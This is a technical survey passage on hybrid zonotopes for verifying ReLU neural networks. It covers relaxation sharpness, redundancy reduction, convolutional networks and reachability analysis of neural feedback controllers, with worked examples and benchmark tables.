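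In the relaxation, each output can independently take any value from $\max(0, x)$ to $\tfrac12(1 + x)$. At $x = 0$, this allows $h_1 = \tfrac12$ and $h_2 = 0$. Over all inputs, the relaxed outputs form the quadrilateral with corners $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac12, 0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0, \tfrac12)$. The relaxation is loose because the triangles constrain each neuron separately and omit the constraint $h_1 = h_2$. The pre-activation bounds are already exact, since both pre-activations range over $[-1, 1]$.

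If outputs with $h_1 - h_2 \ge 0.4$ are unsafe, the relaxation alone cannot prove safety, because it allows a difference of $\tfrac12$. Fixing the first neuron's binary factor to each of its two values is enough to prove it. If the neuron is active, $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 \ge x$. If it is inactive, $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 \ge 0$. Neither case allows a positive difference, so the solver needs three LPs in total, one for the relaxation and one for each case.

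### Does relaxing Reach-HZ give the convex hull?

The Reach-HZ algorithm cuts the set at each unstable neuron and reunites the parts. Zhang and Xu state a theorem that relaxing all binary factors of its output gives exactly the convex hull of that output. They add that this isn't true of hybrid zonotopes in general.

The two identical neurons provide a counterexample. This calculation is not from a published source, but it is short enough to check by hand. The pre-activations form the segment from $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$, and the algorithm handles one neuron at a time.

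| Step | Exact set | Its relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | segment $(-1,-1)$ to $(1,1)$ | the same segment |
| Neuron 1: cut, set $z_1$ to zero in the negative part, reunite | segments $(0,-1)$ to $(0,0)$ and $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | triangle $(0,-1)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,1)$ |
| Neuron 2: part with $z_2 \ge 0$ | segment $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | triangle $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,0)$, $(1,1)$ |
| Neuron 2: part with $z_2 \le 0$, then $z_2$ set to zero | point $(0,0)$ | segment $(0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,0)$ |
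| Neuron 2: reunite | segment $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ | contains the triangle $(0,0)$, $(\tfrac12,0)$, $(1,1)$ |

The first union joins two constrained zonotopes, and Zhang and Xu correctly prove that its relaxation is their convex hull. The error occurs at the second cut. The hull contains $(\tfrac12, 0)$, the midpoint of $(0,-1)$ and $(1,1)$. This point satisfies $z_2 \ge 0$, so the relaxed cut keeps it. Setting the new binary factor to 1 in the final union selects the whole relaxed positive part, including this point. The relaxation of the output therefore contains $(\tfrac12, 0)$, but the convex hull of the true reachable set does not.

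The proof treats the output as a union of finished constrained zonotopes and replaces the unions one by one with hulls, but Reach-HZ cuts sets that already contain unions. Taking the hull before cutting can give a larger set than cutting first. The theorem holds for a convex input set and a single unstable neuron, because no cut follows the union. Where the theorem fails, the relaxation may not be the tightest convex one, but it still contains the exact set, so a safety proof based on it remains valid.

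Later work supports the general point but does not address the theorem. Glunt and colleagues remark that sets are often not sharp after intersections. *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes* (2026) states that generalized intersection does not preserve sharpness.

### Operations that preserve sharpness

Linear maps, Cartesian products and Minkowski sums preserve the sharpness of hybrid zonotopes. For products, Glunt and colleagues use the fact that the convex hull of a product is the product of the convex hulls. The product of all the ReLU graphs in the graph encoding of a network is therefore sharp, and any loss of sharpness comes from the intersections that link each layer to the one before it.

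The union of two sharp hybrid zonotopes can fail to be sharp. Glunt and colleagues plot an example in which the union, built with Bird and Jain's formula, has a relaxation larger than its convex hull. One way to lose sharpness is to leave factors with zero generators free when their set is not selected. For example, the interval $[-1, 0]$ can be written as the values of $\xi$ with $\xi + \tfrac12\eta = -\tfrac12$, and its union with the point 0 has hull $[-1, 0]$. If the formula holds only $\xi$ fixed when the interval is not selected, the relaxation reaches $\tfrac13$. Holding the slack factor $\eta$ fixed as well makes the relaxation equal to the hull.

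Glunt and colleagues offer their one-step union as a replacement that preserves sharpness. Their theorem also appears to be too general. For a set with $m$ factors, each in $[0, 1]$, the formula only requires the factors to sum to at most $m z_i$, where $z_i$ indicates whether the set is selected, but a hull requires each factor to be at most $z_i$.

The union of the unit square and the point $(0, -1)$ shows the difference. With both indicators at $\tfrac12$, the square's two factors may add up to 1, so they can be 1 and 0. The relaxation therefore contains $(1, 0) + \tfrac12(0, -1) = (1, -\tfrac12)$, which is outside the hull. This counterexample, too, is a hand calculation, not a published correction. The problem doesn't arise in Glunt and colleagues' plotted example because each operand's equations already imply the separate limits.

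The longer variant, which has a slack factor for each factor, imposes these limits directly and so preserves sharpness. For the 16 parallelograms compared earlier, it needs 16 more continuous factors and 16 more equations. Uniting separate pieces this way gives a sharp description of the whole reachable set, but the size of the description grows with the number of pieces.

### Reformulation-linearization

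Sherali and Adams developed the reformulation-linearization technique in the 1990s to tighten relaxations without special knowledge of the problem. It multiplies the constraints by binary variables and their complements, then replaces each product with a new continuous variable. Glunt and colleagues were the first to apply it to hybrid zonotopes.

The two identical neurons show why multiplication helps. Let $a_1$ be 1 if the first neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Its constraints are $h_1 \ge 0$, $h_1 \ge x$, $h_1 \le a_1$ and $h_1 \le x + (1 - a_1)$. Since $a_1^2 = a_1$, the following hold:

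- Multiplying $h_1 \ge x$ and $h_1 \le x + (1 - a_1)$ by $a_1$ gives $a_1h_1 = a_1x$.
- Multiplying $h_1 \ge 0$ and $h_1 \le a_1$ by $1 - a_1$ gives $h_1 = a_1h_1$, and therefore $h_1 = a_1x$.
- Multiplying the second neuron's constraint $h_2 \ge x$ by $a_1$ gives $a_1h_2 \ge a_1x = h_1$.
- Multiplying $h_2 \ge 0$ by $1 - a_1$ gives $h_2 \ge a_1h_2$, and therefore $h_2 \ge h_1$.

Swapping the neurons gives $h_1 \ge h_2$. These conclusions still hold when new variables replace the products $a_1h_1$, $a_1x$ and $a_1h_2$, so the new relaxation is exactly the diagonal segment.

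This example needs only products with a single binary variable. In general, a level $d$ between 1 and the number of binary factors $n_b$ sets how many binary variables each multiplier contains. The relaxation shrinks or stays the same as $d$ increases, and at $d = n_b$ it equals the hull. Restoring the binary restrictions gives the original set at every level. The number of binary factors does not change, but at the highest level the other counts become

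$$n_g' = 2^{n_b}(3n_g + 1) - n_b - 1, \qquad n_c' = 2^{n_b}(2n_g + n_c).$$

Glunt and colleagues tested the technique on their location-cost network, which has two hidden layers of ten neurons. They wanted the hull of all locations with a cost of at least 0.5. The relaxation of the original description was the entire square, so it did not narrow down where these locations were.

| Description of the costly locations | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Equations |
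|---|---|---|---|
| From the ReLU graphs | 83 | 20 | 71 |
| After exact removal of redundancy | 21 | 5 | 14 |
| Level 1 | 1,118 | 5 | 504 |
| Level 5, sharp | 2,042 | 5 | 1,792 |

The level-1 relaxation's area was only 3.2% larger than the hull's. The level-1 representation could also be made smaller than the one in the table, because about half of its 1,118 continuous factors stand for products of three or more variables. These products appear in none of the level-1 constraints, so a program can omit them.

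Removing redundancy first was essential because, by the formulas above, applying the full technique to the original 20 binary factors would have produced about 262 million continuous factors and 249 million equations.

For robots with limited computing power, *Hybrid System Planning* proposes a heuristic that searches for feasible solutions without building a search tree. In some tests, it succeeded in up to 30 times as many cases as an earlier heuristic of the same type. A verifier could use such a search to find unsafe inputs quickly, but it would still need a complete solver to prove safety, because the search can miss unsafe inputs.

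### Making the description smaller without changing the set

Tight pre-activation bounds are the easiest way to reduce the representation, since they identify stable neurons and shrink the triangle relaxations of the others. In later work, Zhang and Xu computed the bounds with CROWN instead of solving MILPs for exact ones, and found that this greatly improved scalability with little effect on accuracy.

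Some inequalities are redundant because the other conditions already imply them. Let $\eta$ be an inequality's slack factor, with $\eta = -1$ on the boundary. To test for redundancy, a program drops the limits on $\eta$ and uses a MILP solver to check whether $\eta \le -1$ is possible while all other conditions hold. If not, the program can delete $\eta$ and its equation.

Bird and colleagues print this test as $\eta \ge 1$, which checks the wrong end of the range. Suppose other equations keep a factor $\xi$ between $-\tfrac12$ and $1$, and the new inequality is $\xi \le 0$. Its slack factor is $\eta = -1 - 2\xi$, so $\eta \ge 1$ would require $\xi \le -1$, which is impossible. The printed test would therefore delete the inequality, even though it excludes all positive values of $\xi$.

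A program can also use an equation to express one continuous factor in terms of the others, then delete both the factor and the equation. This removes only the requirement that the deleted factor lie in $[-1, 1]$, so the set stays the same if the remaining conditions imply that requirement. Raghuraman and Koeln give a sufficient but not necessary test for this in constrained zonotopes, so some redundancy can remain.

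Merging parallel generators is another exact reduction. Two continuous factors can become one if their columns are parallel in the matrix that stacks $G^c$ on $A^c$. For example, columns $v$ and $2v$ become the column $3v$. If later steps need the input as well as the output, the stacked matrix must also include the input's rows.

For binary factors, Bird and colleagues first list the nonempty leaves. If a factor has the same value in every leaf, it becomes a constant. If it equals the same linear combination of other factors in every leaf, the program substitutes that combination. The substitution is safe when one factor always equals another or its negative, but longer combinations need an additional check. For example, if $\xi_1 + \xi_2 = \xi_3 + \xi_4$, the program can replace $\xi_4$ with $\xi_1 + \xi_2 - \xi_3$. The choice $(\xi_1, \xi_2, \xi_3) = (1, 1, -1)$ would then give the invalid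 value $\xi_4 = 3$, so it has to be excluded.

The L shows how much exact reduction can shrink a representation. In the first two rows of the table below, $\xi_0$ is the input and the ReLU graphs use the factors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_8$.

| Step | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description from the ReLU graphs | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Eliminate the input factor $\xi_0$ | 8 | 2 | 5 |
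| Set $\sigma_2 = -\sigma_1$ | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Eliminate $\xi_1$, $\xi_3$, $\xi_5$ and $\xi_7$ | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The first step is exact because one linking equation keeps $\xi_0$ at or above $-1$ and the other keeps it at or below 1. The second step removes the leaves in which the neurons are both active or both inactive. These leaves contain only the corner of the L, which also belongs to the arms.

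After that, the outputs depend only on $\xi_2$ and $\xi_6$. For all allowed values of these two factors, the other four have values that satisfy the three remaining equations, so we can remove those four factors and three equations too. The result matches the handmade description except for the signs of the continuous factors.

Bird and colleagues' procedure would miss the second step because all four leaves are nonempty and the values of $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ over them are linearly independent. To find this reduction, a program has to check whether one leaf lies inside another. With bounds of $\pm 1$, all the steps together reduce the number of variables and the amount of branching but leave the relaxation as the same filled triangle.

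### Accepting a larger set

When exact reductions do not shrink the representation enough, a program can shrink it further by enlarging the set. Zhang and Xu do this by turning a chosen number of binary factors into continuous ones, which gives an over-approximation whether or not the hull theorem applies. Their algorithm converts the factors in the order they are stored, without checking which matter least.

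A continuous factor and an equation can also be eliminated when the factor's limits are not redundant, but the new set may then extend beyond the old one. The reduction method estimates this error for each candidate pair and removes the pair with the smallest estimate.

Relaxing the binary factor of the handmade L gives the filled triangle, whose farthest point from the L, $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, is at distance $\tfrac12$. Eliminating the slack factor $\xi_3$ and its equation instead removes the condition $\xi_1 \le \beta$. Both outputs can then vary freely in the leaf with $\beta = -1$, so the result is the whole unit square, whose corner $(1,1)$ is at distance 1 from the L.

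Zhang and Xu (2026) choose the relaxations more carefully for recurrent networks, which feed earlier hidden values back into later steps. They limit the number of binary factors and rank the unstable neurons of all layers by the areas of their triangles to decide which to relax. The result is exact if the limit is high enough that no neuron needs to be relaxed. However, the area is a local measure, so a neuron with a large triangle may hardly affect the output if its outgoing weights are tiny.

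### Convolutional networks

The reduction does use outgoing weights for convolutional networks, which process images by applying small filters at many positions. In *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang and Xu first rewrite such a network as a fully connected network. A filter computes weighted sums of pixels, so a convolutional layer multiplies its input by a large, mostly zero matrix and then applies ReLU. Average pooling is the special case of a filter with equal weights.

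The method then removes neurons that have little influence on the next layer. CROWN supplies an interval $[\alpha_j, \beta_j]$ for the output of neuron $j$, and the neuron's score is

$$(\beta_j - \alpha_j)\sum_i |W_{ij}|,$$

where $W_{ij}$ are its weights into the next layer. If the score is at most a chosen threshold $\rho$, the method deletes the neuron and adds an interval to the next layer's biases that covers everything the neuron could have contributed. Suppose the running example had the single output $h_1 + 0.01h_2$, which ranges over $[0, 1]$. The score of the second neuron is 0.01, and deleting it gives $h_1 + [0, 0.01]$, with the range $[0, 1.01]$. The result is slightly too large because the interval no longer depends on $x$.

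The remaining neurons go into a hybrid zonotope, and a second parameter $\gamma$ controls how much their ReLUs are relaxed. Zhang and Xu prove that the reachable set is exact when $\rho = \gamma = 0$. A threshold of zero still removes neurons with constant output, such as those that are always inactive, and replaces them with their exact contribution.

The exactness claim does not hold in general for max pooling. Zhang and Xu compute a separate output set for each window of neighboring values and take the Cartesian product, which treats the windows as independent. If the outputs of two windows are $x$ and $-x$ for $x \in [-1, 1]$, the true output set is a line segment, but the product is a square. An exact method has to keep the factors that the windows share, for example by rewriting the maximum with ReLUs.

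Zhang and Xu tested the method on two networks that classify handwritten digits. In each of 1,000 images, they let every pixel brighter than a threshold take any value from 0 to a small maximum, so these pixels became nearly black. They compared the method with α-CROWN, which optimizes linear bounds without branching.

| Network, brightness threshold | Verified, hybrid zonotopes | Verified, α-CROWN | Seconds, hybrid zonotopes | Seconds, α-CROWN |
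|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 245 | 86.2% | 86.2% | 0.514 | 0.259 |
| Small, 230 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.706 | 0.343 |
| Small, 200 | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.751 | 0.592 |
| Large, 245 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.809 | 0.319 |
| Large, 230 | 80.5% | 80.4% | 1.420 | 0.412 |
| Large, 200 | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.604 | 0.655 |

The advantage appears mainly with the largest disturbance. On the large network, hybrid zonotopes verified 21 more images out of 1,000 but took 5.5 times as long. The comparison doesn't include the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, which would have continued branching on the undecided images.

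A third network classified small color photographs and had 62,464 neurons in six layers. The reduction left 3,295 neurons when every pixel could change by up to 0.001, and 3,812 when every pixel could change by up to 0.01. Zhang and Xu report a 90% reduction in each layer, but the last layer went from 512 neurons to 84 in the first case and only to 269 in the second. Reduction and set computation together took 3.19 seconds on average.

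These figures show that the method can process a network of this size, but not how accurate the results are. Zhang and Xu give no verification rates or approximation errors for the third network. They also do not report $\rho$ or $\gamma$ for any test, so it is unclear how far the computed sets were from exact.

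## Networks as controllers over several time steps

An image classifier runs once per image, but a controller's output changes the state that the controller receives as its next input. In a neural feedback system with linear dynamics, the state follows

$$x(t+1) = A_d\,x(t) + B_d\,\pi(x(t)),$$

where $\pi$ is a ReLU network, $A_d$ describes how the state evolves on its own, and $B_d$ describes the effect of the control input. Forward reachability starts from a set $R_0$ of initial states and computes the set $R_t$ of states that are possible after $t$ steps. Each step takes the previous result as its input, so any error carries over into all later steps.

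### Why the state and the control must stay linked

Both terms on the right-hand side depend on the same $x(t)$. A Minkowski sum of their two sets ignores this dependence, so it over-approximates the next reachable set.

The hidden neurons $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ of the running example show how fast the error can grow. Let the control input be $u = h_1 + 3h_2 - 1$ and the next state $x + u$. The network then outputs $x - 1$ for $x \ge 0$ and $-3x - 1$ for $x \le 0$, and in both cases

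$$x(t+1) = 2\,|x(t)| - 1.$$

This rule maps the interval $[-1, 1]$ onto itself, so a state that starts there never leaves. But the control inputs range over $[-1, 2]$, so the Minkowski sum of the state and input sets gives $[-2, 3]$ after one step and $[-3, 8]$ after two.

### The exact forward step

The graph of the controller, the set $F$ of all pairs $(x, \pi(x))$ over some domain, keeps each state together with its own control input. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* computes the next reachable set by restricting the graph to the current states and then applying the dynamics:

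$$R_{t+1} = [\,A_d \;\; B_d\,]\,\big(F \cap_{[I \;\, 0]} R_t\big).$$

Let $\xi$ contain all factors of the graph, continuous and binary, and let $\eta$ contain all factors of $R_t$. The rows $G_x\xi + c_x$ describe the state in the graph, and the rows $G_u\xi + c_u$ describe the control input. The points of $R_{t+1}$ are

$$A_d(G_x\xi + c_x) + B_d(G_u\xi + c_u),$$

subject to

$$A_\pi\xi = b_\pi, \qquad A_t\,\eta = b_t, \qquad G_x\xi + c_x = G_t\,\eta + c_t.$$

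The last equation has one row for each of the $n$ state variables and ensures that the graph's input is a state in $R_t$.

Ortiz and colleagues state that, for a network with $N$ hidden neurons, each step adds $4N$ continuous factors, $N$ binary factors and $n + 3N$ equations. This count omits the factors of the graph's domain, which a stored graph adds at every step. Building the network's encoding directly from $R_t$ avoids both these factors and the $n$ linking equations.

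| Growth per step | Continuous factors | Binary factors | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by Ortiz and colleagues | $4N$ | $N$ | $3N + n$ |
| Stored graph over a box | $4N + n$ | $N$ | $3N + n$ |
| Encoding built around $R_t$ | $4N$ | $N$ | $3N$ |

In every case, the description grows linearly with the number of steps, even when the set itself does not grow. In the example above, ten steps with a stored graph give 91 continuous factors, 20 binary factors and 70 equations for the interval $[-1, 1]$, which needs only one generator.

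The computation silently drops states outside a stored graph's domain, and in a closed loop, all later sets then omit the states that would have been reached from them. Siefert and colleagues' closed-loop theorem explicitly requires the reachable set to stay inside the domain. When the domain is a box, solving two MILPs per state variable is enough to check this at each step.

If a disturbance such as a gust of wind is added to the next state and does not depend on $x(t)$, taking the Minkowski sum of its set and $R_{t+1}$ is still exact. Sensor noise is different because it changes the network's input, so its effect on the next state depends on $x(t)$.

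### A controller trained on predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) optimizes a plan of control inputs over several future steps, applies only the first input, and then plans again. Because this takes a lot of computation at every step, engineers sometimes train a network to imitate it. Ortiz and colleagues did so for a double integrator. The original controller planned ten steps ahead, kept the control input between $-1$ and $1$, and supplied 10,201 training pairs of states and control inputs. The network has two inputs, hidden layers of eight and four neurons, and one output.

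The controller's graph is a surface over the plane of positions and velocities. The hybrid zonotope that represents it has 50 continuous factors, 12 binary factors and 36 equations. The binary factors have 4,096 combinations of values, but the surface has only 32 facets, and the network follows a single affine control law on each facet.

The initial set was the square of positions from 2.5 to 3 and velocities from $-0.25$ to $0.25$. After five steps, the description has 60 binary factors with about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ combinations, of which only eight satisfy the equations. Eight is also far fewer than the roughly 34 million ways to choose one of 32 facets five times. The initial square is small and the controller moves all of its states toward the origin, so they cross few boundaries between facets.

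At the fifth step, the whole reachable set lies in the goal, the square $[-0.25, 0.25]^2$. Ortiz and colleagues confirm this from a plot and add that a MILP could prove it. They report no running times for this example.

### Sorting initial states by their control laws

Each reachable set keeps the factors of the earlier steps, so stacking the rows for $x(0), x(1), \dots, x(t)$ into one vector gives the set of all trajectories. Ortiz and colleagues write this set as a Cartesian product of the reachable sets, but the shared factors exclude sequences of states that do not follow from one another, which a true product would also contain.

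Stacking adds no factors beyond those of the last reachable set. Ortiz and colleagues' formula counts each earlier step's equations again, which gives 570 equations for the five steps of the MPC example. The last set's 190 equations already include those of the earlier steps, so a program can delete the duplicates.

Each nonempty leaf of the stacked set fixes the activation pattern at every step, and therefore the sequence of control laws. The rows for $x(0)$ give the initial states that follow that sequence. For two steps of the one-dimensional example, the leaves with more than one point are as follows.

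| Initial states | Control law at step 0 | Control law at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $-1 \le x(0) \le -\tfrac12$ | $-3x - 1$ | $x - 1$ |
| $-\tfrac12 \le x(0) \le 0$ | $-3x - 1$ | $-3x - 1$ |
| $0 \le x(0) \le \tfrac12$ | $x - 1$ | $-3x - 1$ |
| $\tfrac12 \le x(0) \le 1$ | $x - 1$ | $x - 1$ |

The boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$ come from the second step, since these are the initial states for which $x(1) = 0$. In this example the number of intervals doubles with every step. In the MPC example, the same procedure divides the initial square into regions for eight sequences of control laws. Within each region, the five steps together form one affine map. Once a search has found the eight sequences, further questions about the trajectories can be answered by solving linear programs.

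### Backward reachability

Backward reachability starts from a target set and finds the states that lead into it. If the target is an unsafe region, the system must avoid these states. The result does not depend on the initial set, so engineers can compute it once and check many initial sets against it.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues gave what they believe to be the first exact method for a linear system with a ReLU network as its controller. For a target $T$ and a domain $X$, the one-step backward reachable set $P(T)$ contains every state in $X$ whose next state lies in $T$. The method uses the graph of the controller again but restricts the next state instead of the current one:

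$$P(T) = [\,I \;\; 0\,]\,\big(F \cap_{[A_d \;\, B_d]} T\big).$$

With $\eta$ now standing for the factors of $T$, the points of $P(T)$ are $G_x\xi + c_x$, subject to

$$A_\pi\xi = b_\pi, \qquad A_\tau\eta = b_\tau, \qquad A_d(G_x\xi + c_x) + B_d(G_u\xi + c_u) = G_\tau\eta + c_\tau.$$

The formula does not require inverting the network or $A_d$, so it applies even when several states have the same successor, as $x$ and $-x$ do in the one-dimensional example.

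Repeating this computation gives the states that reach the target in exactly two steps, three steps and so on. If the domain is a box, $k$ steps add $k(4N + n)$ continuous factors, $kN$ binary factors and $k(3N + n)$ equations to those of the target, the same growth as for forward reachability with a stored graph.

Backward sets are often disconnected. Suppose the states from 0.6 to 1 are unsafe in the one-dimensional example. The states that enter this region in one step satisfy $|x| \ge 0.8$, so they form two intervals, $[-1, -0.8]$ and $[0.8, 1]$. The states that enter it in two steps form three intervals, $[-1, -0.9]$, $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and $[0.9, 1]$. A method that stores each backward set as a single interval has to return all of $[-1, 1]$ after the first step, so it cannot show that any initial state is safe. The exact sets exclude the initial states between 0.2 and 0.5, so these states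 avoid the unsafe region for two steps.

Zhang and colleagues verify a system over $k$ steps by solving one MILP per step to check whether the initial set intersects that step's backward set. The condition is necessary and sufficient as long as trajectories stay in $X$. Because every backward set is restricted to $X$, the method would miss a trajectory that leaves the domain and later returns to the unsafe region.

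### Two backward examples

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator and on a model of a ground robot that moves in two dimensions. Both controllers have hidden layers of ten and five neurons and were trained on MPC data. Limiting each control input to $[-1, 1]$ takes two more ReLUs, for totals of 17 for the double integrator and 19 for the robot. Both tests covered five steps.

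| | Double integrator | Ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 |
| Continuous factors at the last step | 352 | 404 |
| Binary factors at the last step | 85 | 95 |
| Equations at the last step | 265 | 305 |
| Time to compute the sets (s) | 0.0452 | 0.0116 |
| Time to solve the safety MILPs (s) | 0.639 | 0.745 |

The MILPs took more than 90% of the time in both tests.

For the double integrator, Zhang and colleagues also ran BReach-LP and ReBReach-LP, two over-approximate methods based on linear programming that enclose each backward set in a rectangle. These took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds. Their rectangles intersected the initial set and so raised false alarms, while the exact sets proved the system safe. The hybrid zonotope method was faster than both, even with the MILPs included. Part of the speed difference may come from the software, since the hybrid zonotope code ran in MATLAB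 and the other two in Python. Zhang and colleagues compared no other methods on the robot.

They also suggest relaxing the binary factors so that linear programs can replace the MILPs. The relaxation would be sound, but with their pre-activation bounds of $\pm 400$ it could be too loose to prove much.

### Nonlinear dynamics

The physical system under control, called the plant, is rarely linear. The equations for a pendulum, for example, contain the sine of its angle. A hybrid zonotope can only enclose the curved graph of such a function, as with smooth activation functions, so the computed reachable set is no longer exact, even though the description of the network still is.

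Siefert and colleagues keep the enclosure small by functional decomposition, which breaks the dynamics into functions of one or two variables. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, their first pendulum model is

$$x_1^+ = x_1 + \tfrac{x_2}{10} + \tfrac{\sin x_1}{20} + \tfrac{u}{200}, \qquad x_2^+ = x_2 + \sin x_1 + \tfrac{x_2\cos x_1}{20} + \tfrac{u}{10},$$

where $x_1$ is the angle, $x_2$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque. Only three parts are nonlinear: the sine, the cosine, and the product of $x_2$ and the cosine. The method encloses each part separately and connects them by generalized intersection.

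To enclose a function of one variable, the method joins points on its curve with straight segments and then widens the segments by a proven bound on the error. Products reduce to squares through

$$xy = \tfrac14\big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big),$$

so they also need only functions of one variable. In the finest comparison that Siefert and colleagues report, this identity reduced the description of a product from 289 continuous and 122 binary factors to 72 and 34, at a similar accuracy.

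Approximation error enters a pendulum analysis at three points:

- The discrete-time model leaves out higher-order terms. Siefert and colleagues add an interval that covers them, which is $\pm 0.02$ for the angle and $\pm 0.26$ for the angular velocity at each step.
- The straight segments differ from the curves, and the widening covers the difference.
- The description grows at every step, so they periodically replace the set with a simpler, larger one.

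Replacing any of the sets with a larger one can only enlarge the result, so a safety proof that uses the larger set is still valid. However, the sets do not cover the motion between sampled times.

### Pendulum and aircraft tests

In their first test, Siefert and colleagues used a controller with two hidden layers of ten neurons and let the pendulum start at any angle. Each forward step took about 5 milliseconds. They simplified the set four times over 15 steps, which took 49 seconds on average each time. Plotting all the sets took more than two hours, while finding their extent along the coordinate axes took 34 seconds.

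A second test adapted a pendulum problem from a yearly competition, using a controller network with 25 neurons in each hidden layer and 20 time steps. Siefert and colleagues compared their method with the four tools that entered this category of the competition in 2022 and 2023. "Diverged" means that the over-approximation grew until the result was useless.

| Tool | Small initial set | Large initial set |
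|---|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotopes | 312 s | 2,377 s |
| CORA | 0.5 s | diverged |
| JuliaReach | under 1 s | diverged |
| NNV | 2,086 s | diverged |
| POLAR | 0.2 s | stopped after 7 steps |

Hybrid zonotopes were hundreds of times slower than three of the tools on the small set and offered no clear benefit there, but they were the only method that finished with a usable result on the large set. The other tools ran on the large set with the settings chosen for the small one, although Siefert and colleagues looked for better settings without success. Splitting the large set into 160 parts also allowed NNV to finish. The hybrid zonotope method spent more than 96% of its time simplifying the sets and only 8 seconds constructing all of them, so a faster simplification method would help more than a faster forward step.

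The method is much faster when the plant is linear, as in their aircraft collision-avoidance example. Each of the system's nine advisories has its own network with 100 hidden neurons, and the previous advisory determines which network computes the next one. Siefert and colleagues first used the networks' graphs to find which advisories could occur in the region of interest. Starting from "clear of conflict", the set of possible advisories grew from two to three to four and then stopped growing, so they could leave out five networks. The graph of the remaining closed loop has 842 binary factors and took 2.8 seconds to build. Finding that the system violates its safety requirement then took 0.8 seconds. Of the four competing tools, only NNV had been used for reachability analysis of this problem, and that analysis reduced the pilot's choice among several accelerations to a single one.

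### Backward sets for nonlinear plants

*Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, by Zhang, Zhang and Xu, extends the backward method in the same way. Their formula combines the controller's graph, an enclosure of the plant's graph, and the target set. They tested it on a Duffing oscillator with a ReLU controller and a target square 0.1 wide. The oscillator's only nonlinear term is $-0.3x_1^3$.

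One way to enclose the cube, used by Siefert and colleagues, is to widen straight segments by the same amount everywhere. Another, OVERT, uses separate piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which can be closer together where the error is smaller. With ten breakpoints, both need nine binary factors, but OVERT needs 36 continuous factors instead of 22 and 20 equations instead of 14. In a comparison of the two, OVERT gave tighter backward sets.

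By a rough calculation, with ten evenly spaced breakpoints on the oscillator's range from $-2$ to $1.1$, the segments differ from the cube by up to about 0.16. The coefficient 0.3 reduces this error to about 0.05, which is still half the width of the target, so the enclosure matters a lot here.

Zhang and colleagues therefore refine the result after a first pass. They solve MILPs to find the range of $x_1$ in each backward set, then enclose the cube again over only that smaller range. Halving the range with the same number of breakpoints cuts the error to a quarter or less. The number of factors stays the same, and in this example one refinement removed nearly all the error that refinement could remove. Zhang and colleagues knew of no other set-based method for this system, so they compared the results only with sampled trajectories.

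The method also works for a network with hyperbolic tangent activations, but it then encloses the network's graph too, which adds more error.

An over-approximate backward set can prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, but not that it reaches a goal, because the set may contain states that miss the goal. Taking the complement of an over-approximation gives an under-approximation, so it is easy to lose track of the direction of error in a long specification. *pyspect* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python toolbox that checks this automatically. Users write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "stay clear of the other car until you have passed it". The toolbox translates these into set operations, which hybrid zonotopes or another reachability method can carry out, and rejects combinations that mix the two directions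 of error. Its backward sets contain the states from which some choice of control succeeds. A trained network used as the controller fixes the control at each state, so an analysis would have to use the closed-loop graph instead.

Zhang and Xu (2026) apply forward and backward analysis to recurrent networks in control loops. Their limit on the number of binary factors determines whether the sets are exact.

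## One hybrid zonotope compared with many separate stars

An exact star algorithm finds the possible activation patterns while it builds the reachable set and returns one star for each. A hybrid zonotope built from ReLU graphs postpones this search until someone queries the set. Both representations are exact, so the choice depends on storage, search time and what the user wants to do with the set.

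*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* uses a network with hidden layers of 20, 10 and 10 neurons to approximate $\cos(x_1) + \sin(x_2)$. The hybrid zonotope of the network's graph has 162 continuous factors, 40 binary factors and 120 equations. Its 829 nonempty leaves are the flat facets of the graph. Ortiz and colleagues did not run a star algorithm on this network, but one would produce about one star per facet, or about 829 stars.

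### What each method stores

The graph has three coordinates, two for the inputs and one for the output. Stored with full matrices, the hybrid zonotope has $3 \times 202$ generator entries, $120 \times 202$ coefficients in the equations, 120 right-hand sides and three center coordinates. The total is 24,969 numbers.

Most of these numbers are zero. In the encoding of Zhang and colleagues, the two equations of a ReLU have six nonzero coefficients. The linking equation has three for the neuron's own pre-activation and one for each input or neuron in the previous layer. The hybrid zonotope is essentially the network in another form, so its whole description has only about 830 nonzero numbers, compared with the network's 391 weights and biases.

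Each star has only the two variables of the input square. It needs three numbers for the center, six for the matrix $V$, four for the bounds on the variables and three for each inequality. If the algorithm cut every star at all 40 neurons, each would need 133 numbers.

Many of those inequalities would be redundant. The 829 facets divide the input square into polygons, which have four sides on average by Euler's formula for planar maps if no more than two switching boundaries cross at any point. A star with four inequalities and no separate bounds needs 21 numbers. Finding the redundant inequalities requires solving extra LPs.

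| Description of the same graph | Numbers stored |
|---|---|
| Hybrid zonotope, full matrices | 24,969 |
| Hybrid zonotope, nonzero entries only | about 830 |
| 829 stars, each cut at all 40 neurons | 110,257 |
| 829 stars without redundant inequalities | about 17,400 |

Each description takes less than a megabyte, so storage is no reason to avoid stars here. The shorter list of stars takes less space than the hybrid zonotope stored with full matrices, but about twenty times as much as the same zonotope stored with sparse matrices.

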